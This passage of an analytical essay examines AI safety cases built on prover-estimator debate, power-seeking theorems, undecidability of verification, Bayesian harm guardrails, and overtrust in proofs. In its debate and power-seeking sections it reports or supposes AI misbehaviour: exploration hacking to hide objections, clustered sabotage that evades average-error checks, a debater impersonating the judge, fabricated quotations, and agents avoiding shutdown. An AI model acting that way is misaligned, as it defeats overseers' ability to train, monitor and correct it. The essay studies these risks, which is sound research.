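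Barnes thought the theorem was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that the original definition of stability excluded any argument in which every step must be right, and that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. Irving agreed that the practical question remained open. The corrected theorem does cover arguments in which every step must be right, but judging by the figure of 1.5 millionths, that may not help much.

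### The four key claims

Buhl and colleagues place the proofs in a larger argument with four key claims. Most of the support is hypothetical and describes what a developer would have to supply.

| Key claim | What has to be true | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training reached an approximate equilibrium | Debaters with realistic computing power can play at equilibrium | Proof |
| | Training has settled down | Experiment: rewards have levelled off and outputs look reasonable |
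| | Training can find the equilibrium in a realistic time | Weak: a proof about much simpler games |
| | Deliberate under-exploration is the main way training could fail | Blank |
| | The system did not under-explore | Missing: nobody knew how to get robust evidence |
| 2. At equilibrium, errors are rare | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proof |
| | Examining every argument in this way leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments |
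| | Human judges make few systematic errors | Experiment: trial debates |
| | The AI model that imitates those judges is accurate | Experiment: tests of whether it is capable of scheming |
| | Small errors do not change the answer (stability) | Blank |
| | There are no other important problems with the method | Experiment: people try to break it |
| 3. The error rate holds in deployment | Training continues during use and works as intended | Engineering checks |
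| 4. The setting tolerates those errors | The list of threats is complete | Expert judgment |
| | Sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions | Judgment, from threat modelling |
| | The agent will not take *Z* bad actions in one run | Calculation |

Under-exploration, or "exploration hacking", means that a system avoids trying certain strategies in training so that the training will not reinforce them. If Bob's goal were for Alice's lies to succeed, it might never try its best objections. Buhl and colleagues believe this is the main danger, but they call that belief "mostly a hunch". Training might also get stuck at a poor strategy, and they have no good evidence against that. They suggest several ways to detect under-exploration, such as training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob had probably not left strong objections untried.

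The developer has to support the second key claim indirectly, because nobody can check the agent's answers against the truth. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess them all, which would take far too much computation to run. The developer proves that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and argues separately that the process's answers are true.

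That second step could fail even if the judges assess every subclaim correctly. A debater could use one term with different meanings in different subclaims, as happens with "bank" in Graydon's Desert Bank example. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the change, and prover-estimator debate does not prevent this. Some truths may also depend on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running.

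Human bias is another problem. Buhl and colleagues chose AI research partly because they expected less bias there than in questions about values. But Irving, a co-author of the sketch, later pointed out that many organisations plan to use such methods for automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. If the judges share that optimism, debate may train an agent to exploit it.

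The third key claim is the simplest. The system might behave differently once it is in use, so its developers keep debating its answers and actions and retrain it regularly. This corrects a change in behaviour only after some bad actions have happened, so it relies on the fourth claim, that a few bad actions do little harm.

### What "low-stakes" has to mean

Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage. They describe the total damage with a regret bound, which limits how much worse the system does than a perfectly aligned one. Let *D* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, *T* the total number of decisions, and *ε*′ the error rate that remains after training. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is at most

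*Dk*√*T* + *Dε*′*T*

The first term covers the time retraining takes to correct changes in behaviour, and the second covers errors that debate never corrects. If *k* = 100 and *ε*′ = 1%, and we ignore the constant, then for the first 10,000 decisions the bound is no better than assuming that every decision was as harmful as possible. It falls to 11% of that worst case after a million decisions and to 2% after 100 million, but never below 1%.

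So the bound is useful only if *D* is small. If a single decision could let the agent escape onto the internet, *D* is the harm from a catastrophe, and an average over a million decisions is not reassuring. The offline data centre, the regular resets and the repeated debates about each finished paper are meant to keep *D* small. Buhl and colleagues also assume that the agent is only slightly superhuman. They accept that the most dangerous systems will probably not be low-stakes, in which case the third and fourth claims fail.

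Even in a low-stakes setting, a low average error rate can still allow sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors happen independently, the chance of 30 in one run is below one in a million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in two runs out of three, take 30 bad actions in the third, and still have an average error rate of 1%. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible, but the calculation also needs a limit on how errors cluster. The theorem doesn't provide one, because it gives only an average over questions.

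### Does debate help the judge?

The early experiments tested whether judges reach better answers after reading a debate, which bears on the sub-claims about human judgment. They did not train anyone to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. In 2022, short debates about a long text did not help judges. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Without that advantage, the results were mixed.

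Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar topics, such as safety concerns about "mirror life". Each took three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges picked the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. Giving several judges weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

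These are real improvements, but 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Barnes argues that such experiments should aim for correct answers with very high reliability, not just a statistically significant gain. By that standard, the judges in this study were far too unreliable for a safety case. They were not experts, though, and nobody had trained the debaters to win, so a real training process could do better or worse.

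The sketch relies on an AI model to imitate human judges, but AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate beat a single adviser on code, logic and maths only when the judge exceeded a certain level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four games became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

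Some evidence supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. Carro and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern when several similar AI judges discussed a case. Judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

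### What happens when AI systems train on debate?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A Gemini 2.5 Flash model played both Alice, who solved maths problems, and Bob, who criticized the solutions. A weaker, fixed model judged each exchange eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of those votes that favoured Alice. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

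Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

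Some of these results correspond to boxes in the safety case. To test whether training had converged, Kenton and colleagues played Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. After about 40% of training, neither seemed to be improving consistently. The sketch requires this kind of evidence for convergence, but it cannot rule out a better strategy that neither player tried. They also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training soon overrode the instruction. This is mildly encouraging about under-exploration, but a model that follows a prompt is a weak substitute for one that is trying to resist training.

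Other results count against the claim that winning requires honesty. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing at great length. Against a judge the researchers had deliberately weakened, Bob made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. When they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly, although a separate test showed the model could learn to recognize correct solutions.

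None of this tests the theorem, because Bob gave no probabilities and nobody broke the problems into subclaims. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the prover-estimator protocol with small Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Alice and Bob debated reading-comprehension questions, with larger models as the final judge. The researchers trained Bob's probabilities against the judge's verdicts every round and updated Alice every fifth round.

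Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. In the smallest model, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and Alice behaved almost the same as the untrained model. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob answered close to 50% each time.

Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way AI systems learn, but their evidence does not establish that. They used small models and shallow debates, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. An Alice that hardly changed had not really started learning, so it had not reached a bad equilibrium. They also did not measure obfuscation or stability. Still, the experiment does show that incentives that are correct in theory are not enough to make training work, so the sketch needs separate evidence that training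 can find the equilibrium.

### If the blanks stay empty

The two blanks would cause different problems. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to earn *R*, but soundness still holds, so a good enough Bob keeps a dishonest Alice's reward down. Developers could see that Alice's average reward was well below *R* and decide not to rely on the system. They would lose the use of the system but would not be misled about its safety.

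One exception arises if, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, arguments are made stable by gathering many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the debate does not check. If the same faulty program scored all nine experiments in the example, their agreement would mean very little.

The gap about exploration is more serious. Soundness guarantees that some Bob could keep a dishonest Alice's reward low, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained Bob will. In the sketch, the same model plays both parts. If it holds back Bob's best objections, Alice can earn a high reward for false answers, and the developers will see the result they hoped for. A Bob that is merely badly trained has the same effect. Training Bob further might expose the problem, but a model that held back before may also hold back during this training.

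Until someone can rule this out, the theorem gives little reason to trust any particular AI system. Buhl and colleagues themselves write that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They recommend combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour and studies of its internal workings.

The theorem is more useful as a guide to research. It identifies a kind of argument that a dishonest debater can exploit, and its modified rules remove that advantage. It also includes quantities for developers to estimate, such as *ρ* and Alice's reward. Jacob Pfau, another co-author of the sketch, has proposed a way to study how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook proof that the judge could not see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so an honest one would have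 to argue from what mathematicians find natural. It is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

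## What do theorems about AI risk show about real AI systems?

The debate theorem belongs to an argument about one method of training. People cite other theorems as reasons to think that advanced AI systems in general will be dangerous, or that developers could make them safe. Anyone who wants to apply such a theorem to a real system should check three things:

1. The quantifiers, such as "every", "most" and "some". "No program can check every program" is a very different claim from "nobody can check this program".
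2. The definitions. Words like "power" and "harm" have technical meanings inside a theorem, which may differ from the ordinary ones.
3. The object. A theorem may be about a perfect maximizer or a perfect reasoner, while training produces a neural network. The debate theorem has this problem too.

### Optimal policies and power

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with nearly everything. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

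The theorems concern Markov decision processes with finitely many states, a standard model in reinforcement learning. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines either the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for picking actions that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among *k* others. Each outcome gets a random reward, independently and from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. All *k* + 1 outcomes are then equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutting down is optimal only if its own outcome comes top, which has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1). Therefore

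P(continuing is optimal) = *k*/(*k* + 1)

If every outcome is equally likely to be the best one for an agent, the probability that it does best by avoiding shutdown is 50% with one alternative to shutdown, 90% with nine and 99.9% with 999. The agent continues because the best outcome is probably among the many that shutdown would rule out, so it doesn't need a survival instinct.

The general theorem does not need random rewards. Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, whatever reward function you start with, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make the first option better as make the second better. Suppose an agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, and can reach both shutdown, which it can never leave, and at least one other state where it can stay forever. Then for most reward functions, in this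 sense, an optimal policy ends up somewhere other than shutdown.

So "most" can mean exactly half, and it refers to rearrangements of rewards, not to AI systems that anyone is likely to build. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to choose a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

"Power" also has a special meaning. The power of a state is roughly the average reward, over many reward functions, that an optimal agent could go on to earn from there. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards. Even in this sense, agents do not always seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action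 that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

Turner and colleagues write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, though people cite the theorem for the claim that advanced AI systems will try to take power from humans. They do conjecture something close to this, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

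### Agents that are not optimal

Trained AI systems are rarely optimal, so in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) looked for a weaker condition than optimality. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and get an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four.

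The key feature of this example is that rearranging the values changes the decision. Suppose a decision procedure takes some setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes, *A*, to another, *B*, if you can rearrange every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. If there are always *n* ways to do this, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

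This covers many more agents, including some that choose at random and some that learn by trial and error, but not an agent that makes the same choice whatever its settings. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the difference with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is hard for AI systems because rewards are rare. The learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room. Moving the rewards elsewhere could not change that, so DQN was not retargetable towards the rest of the game. An algorithm that explores better could learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword were worth more than the key in the first room.

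Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. They expect such methods to eventually produce agents that seek power over people. This part of their argument is informal, and they label some of it speculation. They also list cases where the theorem does not apply or is no cause for concern. The AI system may share human interests, its decisions may not be retargetable, or they may be retargetable only between immediate actions and not between final outcomes.

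Turner has since criticized the first paper for treating reward as a trained agent's goal. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the network so that actions like the rewarded ones become more likely. The finished network may aim at something else, or at nothing in particular. Turner came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI alignment, and called it a serious error not to have listened to an early critic who said so. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about goals that an agent represents internally. The theorems don't show whether training produces such goals, or which ones.

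### Random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines the step from "most goals" to real AI systems by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires as they are, and towards choices that leave more options for later. The last agrees with Turner and colleagues. But Gallow finds no bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

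One reader objected that Gallow treats an agent's desires about different possible worlds as independent, although a real agent would value similar worlds similarly. The formula *k*/(*k* + 1) relies on the same assumption. If the agent is indifferent between nine outcomes, all nine have the same reward, and continuing is optimal only half the time instead of 90% of the time.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the agent's goals. In this framework, a random agent is more likely than not to choose an option that lets it achieve everything the alternative would and more. Survival is usually such an option, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose.

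The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, which avoids that outcome for certain, but an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

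Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. If future AI systems have to compete with many other powerful agents, the theory may predict little. The theorems do not help forecasters judge which of these futures is more likely.

One agent can also gain power without another losing it. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends order a pizza, and each would go along with whatever topping anyone suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. Power is at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but Turner's theorem does not include such a contest.

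### Counting outcomes

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power is useful for many goals, that agents pursue it, and that they pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money is useful for many goals, but most people would not rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which a theorem about avoiding shutdown does not establish.

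Thorstad's most original objection is about how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose also that Dreamland has 81 states and that continuing still leads to nine outcomes. If rewards are random and independent, the best of the 90 outcomes is in Dreamland 90% of the time, whereas continuing was best 90% of the time when the alternative was shutdown. Yet an agent in Dreamland has no more influence over the outside world than it would after being shut down.

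If AI agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would recognize the trick and treat all 81 states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Turner's argument also relies on counting states, because it treats shutdown as one state and survival as many.

The second answer is more plausible, but it does not remove the worry about shutdown. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the standard example in this debate, can make none in Dreamland or after a shutdown, so it would avoid both. But this follows from the agent's goal alone, and counting states adds no support for it.

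Thorstad also questions whether training would shuffle an agent's values. Suppose a person meets an old lady at a crossing and values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange these values, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. That does not give the person a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing does not assign values at random. Similarly, Thorstad expects even imperfect training to teach an intelligent AI system that disempowering humanity is worse than being shut down.

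As evidence that language models understand such things, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since an answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what a system would do with real power. In an experiment that points the other way, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and fall far short of catastrophe. They show that training can produce unintended goals, but not that those goals resemble a random sample.

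In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring the theorem closer to real training. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and argued that an agent with such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This describes trained agents better than the theorem does, but it still needs an assumption about which of those goals an agent ends up with. Researchers would have to test that assumption by training agents.

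### Can any algorithm decide whether an AI system is safe?

A second group of theorems seems to show that nobody can ever verify a powerful AI system. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, based their argument on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The argument about AI has four steps:

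1. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and write a new program that first runs *T*, sealed off so that it can do no damage, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if *T* eventually stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this. If a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

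The proofs are sound, but they are about a checker that has to give the right answer for every possible program. They leave open whether somebody can prove a particular program safe, although people cite them for the claim that nobody could verify or control a superintelligent AI. For example, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever sends out more than *C* units of insulin, but it takes only one line to prove that software ending with min(*d*, *C*) never does.

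A checker can also reject programs whose safety it cannot establish. Suppose it accepts a program only if every dose passes through min(*d*, *C*) before output. It will reject many harmless programs, but it will never accept one that exceeds the cap. Compilers for programming languages with strict rules similarly reject some correct programs to keep out certain kinds of faulty ones. Developers can then write their software so that it passes. The developers of seL4 designed one kernel with a proof in mind, so they did not need an algorithm that could verify every kernel.

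The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) tries to rule out such workarounds by arguing that no method of checking a general AI system can always be right, always give an answer, and be fast enough to use, all at once. The checker for the insulin software does not always give an answer, which matters little if developers can rewrite whatever it rejects.

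Gumbau Mezquita also considers the reply that real computers are finite. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite structures, which here stand for all possible hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can decide this for one fixed structure, although it may take impossibly long.

Exhaustively testing a neural network is impractical because it would take too long, not because of the halting problem. A fixed network that reads and writes a limited amount of text always stops, so in principle somebody could try every input. But a network that recognizes 50,000 different words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 words, far too many to try. A proof that exploits the structure of the system might avoid the search, as the proof about the cap does.

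Gumbau Mezquita represents an AI system's self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

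That conclusion does not follow, because the undecidability result is about all programs the rule might be applied to, while the developers need a guarantee only about the programs their system can become. Suppose the insulin system retrains its neural network every night but cannot alter the last line of code. Its behavior changes each day, but the proof about the cap still covers every version.

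Gumbau Mezquita could answer that a system with a line of code it cannot change is not fully general, and the preprint does describe such restrictions as sacrifices of generality. But "general" then means free to rewrite everything, including the safety checks, and a developer could give up that freedom and still have a very capable system. The preprint also argues that supervision by other AI systems, including debate, does not solve the problem, because each supervisor must be as hard to verify as the system it supervises. This argument, too, rules out only a perfect verdict on every possible system, and the debate theorem does not guarantee one.

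Verifying advanced AI takes more than good design. Specifying harm and modelling the world would still be difficult even if the halting problem were solvable.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

The third theorem comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a separate system that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Several theories about the world may fit the data but imply different levels of danger, so Bengio and colleagues look for theories that are both plausible and cautious.

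The estimator starts with a list of theories and gives each a prior probability. As data arrive, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the true theory is on the list with prior probability *w*, and choose a small number *δ*. A simple version of the bound takes two steps:

1. Data that come from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its probability ever falls below *δw* is at most *δ*.
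2. So, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory is always among those with a probability of at least *δw*. The real risk of an action is then no higher than the highest risk that any of those theories predicts.

In symbols, where the maximum is over theories *τ* with P(*τ* | data) ≥ *δw*,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | *τ*)

Suppose there are three theories about how strongly insulin affects a patient, and the pump proposes a dose:

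| Theory | Prior probability | Probability after the data | Risk of harm from this dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sensitivity | 80% | 98.999% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| High sensitivity | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extreme sensitivity | 10% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 |

Let *δ* be 5%. The true theory's prior is at least 10%, so the threshold *δw* is at least 0.5%. Extreme sensitivity falls below this threshold and is excluded. High sensitivity remains, so the bound on the risk is 1 in 1,000. A weighted average of all three predictions would give about 1 in 83,000. If the developers accept a risk of 1 in 10,000, a system using the average would allow the dose, but one using the bound would block it.

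This guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, so it does not by itself show that a Bayesian guardrail makes an AI agent safe. If none of the three theories includes exercise and the patient takes up running, the data may make ordinary sensitivity look almost certain while the real risk on running days is far above one in a million. When every theory on the list is false, the probabilities usually concentrate on whichever one predicts ordinary data best. That theory can be badly wrong about rare disasters, because they hardly affect how well it fits the data.

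A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but each theory gets a smaller share of the prior probability. If the true theory's prior could be as low as one in a million, the threshold falls to 0.000005%. The theory of extreme sensitivity then counts again, which raises the bound to 1 in 10. If the list includes enough strange theories, the guardrail might block everything.

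The theorem also describes an estimator that computes every probability exactly and always finds the most alarming plausible theory. No computer could do this for a rich set of theories, so developers would have to train a neural network to approximate it. If the network misses one alarming theory, the bound may be too low. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have a practical guardrail, and end with open problems about building one from the theorem. The definition of harm also needs care, because the bound covers only events that somebody has defined as harmful.

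Some of these premises are easier to test than others. Researchers can compare a trained network with exact calculations on problems small enough for both. They can also watch for data that would be unlikely under every theory on the list, as in the checks on world models described earlier. But a theory can pass such checks for years and still be wrong about events that have not happened yet.

### Uses that do not depend on transfer

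A theorem about idealized agents can still refute a general claim. Turner and colleagues were responding partly to researchers who thought fears of power-seeking came from imagining AI systems as human. The small case with *k* outcomes shows that an agent can avoid shutdown without any human-like drive, whether or not anyone will build such an agent.

Theorems can also suggest experiments. To find out how much retargetability matters in practice, researchers could train many agents with different rewards in settings where shutdown is possible, and count how many avoid it. This would count agents that training produces rather than rearrangements of a list. If few agents avoided shutdown across very different rewards, that would be evidence against the informal claim, even though the theorem would still be true.

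The undecidability results show that no tool can give a correct verdict on every AI system, which matters to anyone who plans to buy or require one. A regulator would do better to ask developers for systems that come with their own proofs, and to reject a system when the verdict is "cannot tell". The Bayesian bound also supports a practical rule, which is to act on the worst theory that remains plausible rather than on the average. A developer who can't compute the bound can still follow this rule, but can't claim the guarantee.

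Turner's theorem would be most useful in a safety case as the source of a defeater, a reason to doubt one of the case's claims. If the developers assume that operators can always switch the system off, a reviewer could cite the theorem to question this and ask for tests in which the system has something to gain by staying on. The developers could not refuse the tests on the grounds that their system is not an optimal policy, because that would not show that it accepts being switched off. But the reviewer could not reject the safety case because of the theorem alone, since the theorem is about optimal policies.

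## Do formal parts make readers trust an argument too much?

A reviewer who cites a theorem to question a safety case has to know what the theorem says, but many people who rely on the case, such as managers and customers, may know only that it contains a proof. Critics complain that readers may trust an argument too much because part of it is mathematical. They also complain that authors may prove what is easy and neglect dangers that matter more. Either problem can occur alone, since careless readers may overrate a proof even when it addresses the right danger, and a careful reader may notice when it doesn't.

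### An equation that meant nothing

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) used an experiment to test the complaint that formal parts make readers trust an argument too much. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that people there were too much in awe of mathematics.

1. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through an online labour market and paid them 50 cents each. All had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and some experience of reading research.
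2. Everyone read the abstracts of two published papers. One was about how islanders in the Torres Strait share food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers.
3. For each participant, one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", including an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.
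4. Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100.

On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the one without. The effect varied by field:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
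| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The overall effect is modest compared with the variation in the gap between a person's two ratings, which was typically about 21 points. Experience did not reduce the effect, since people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

The scientists and mathematicians showed no effect, although a group of 69 is too small to rule out an advantage of about 3 points. The medical group is too small to show much. Eriksson points out that these groups differ in more than their mathematical training, so something else may explain the result. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

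Researchers have replicated a similar finding about neuroscience. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues found that non-experts were more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings that included irrelevant facts about the brain. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024) reports that such facts again raised less expert readers' ratings of bad explanations, but lowered experts' ratings. The classroom part of that study, which used a single explanation, showed a clear pattern only after about 400 people had taken part, which is a reason to be cautious about Eriksson's smaller groups.

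Experts may also be swayed by other superficial features, such as length. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, researchers padded reviews of conference papers with text that added nothing useful, then asked 458 of the conference's reviewers and senior reviewers to judge them. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. A long proof might impress people in the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

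AI systems can have a similar weakness. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared the scores AI judges gave university-level proofs with the density of the proofs' mathematical notation. The correlation was about 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, so notation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no significant correlation, so better models may not have this weakness.

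Eriksson's equation was nonsense, so any extra credit for it was a mistake. A valid proof, however, is evidence and should make readers somewhat more confident. In the earlier insulin system example, proving the claim about the cap lowered the sum of the reviewer's doubts from 30% to 27.1%. A reader who started with the same doubts and cut the total to 10% because of the proof would be overrating it, even though every step is correct.

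No published experiment seems to have tested whether proofs have this effect in AI safety arguments. Researchers could adapt Eriksson's design by giving everyone the insulin safety case, which omits the danger of doses that are too low. Half would get a version with the formal proof about the cap, and the other half would read that engineers had inspected the line of code. If fewer people noticed the missing danger in the version with the proof, the proof would have made the review worse.

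### "Unhackable"

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case of people overrating a proof is the seL4 kernel. Murray and van Oorschot searched Google on 19 February 2018 and found more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "zero bugs". Yet the second result for "seL4 proofs" was an FAQ explaining why the proofs do not guarantee any of these things.

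That count is rough. It would include pages that denied the kernel was "unhackable", and Murray and van Oorschot did not report how often people say such things about kernels without proofs. It also doesn't show that the exaggeration led anyone to make a bad decision. But it suggests that publishing a proof's limits is not enough to stop people from exaggerating what it proves.

Experts' language may contribute to the confusion. A 2017 report from a US National Science Foundation workshop said that formal methods can prove a system secure against "all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)". A specialist understands that the words in brackets exclude any attack the model leaves out, but a customer may remember only "all possible attacks". Murray and van Oorschot compare such assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. They also note that civil engineers use plenty of mathematics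 but do not describe a bridge as "proved" safe.

Some buyers may have little reason to check what a formal guarantee covers. The idea, as Murray and van Oorschot put it, is that nobody loses their job for buying a formally verified product. A company can choose one to show that it followed best practice, and so limit its legal liability, whether or not anyone there believes the guarantee.

Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher on programming languages, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. Graydon worries that if whole safety arguments were formalized, only people who can read formal logic could follow them. Judging by Eriksson's results, people who can't read it may also be the most impressed by symbols.

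### How people review safety cases

Safety case reviewers are supposed to look for weaknesses, so they should be harder to impress than someone paid 50 cents to rate abstracts, but there is little research on how well they find those weaknesses. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites warnings from the safety literature that reviewers may have to piece the argument together from the documents, which can lead them to judge its presentation instead of its content. Reviewers also usually know much less about the system than its developers.

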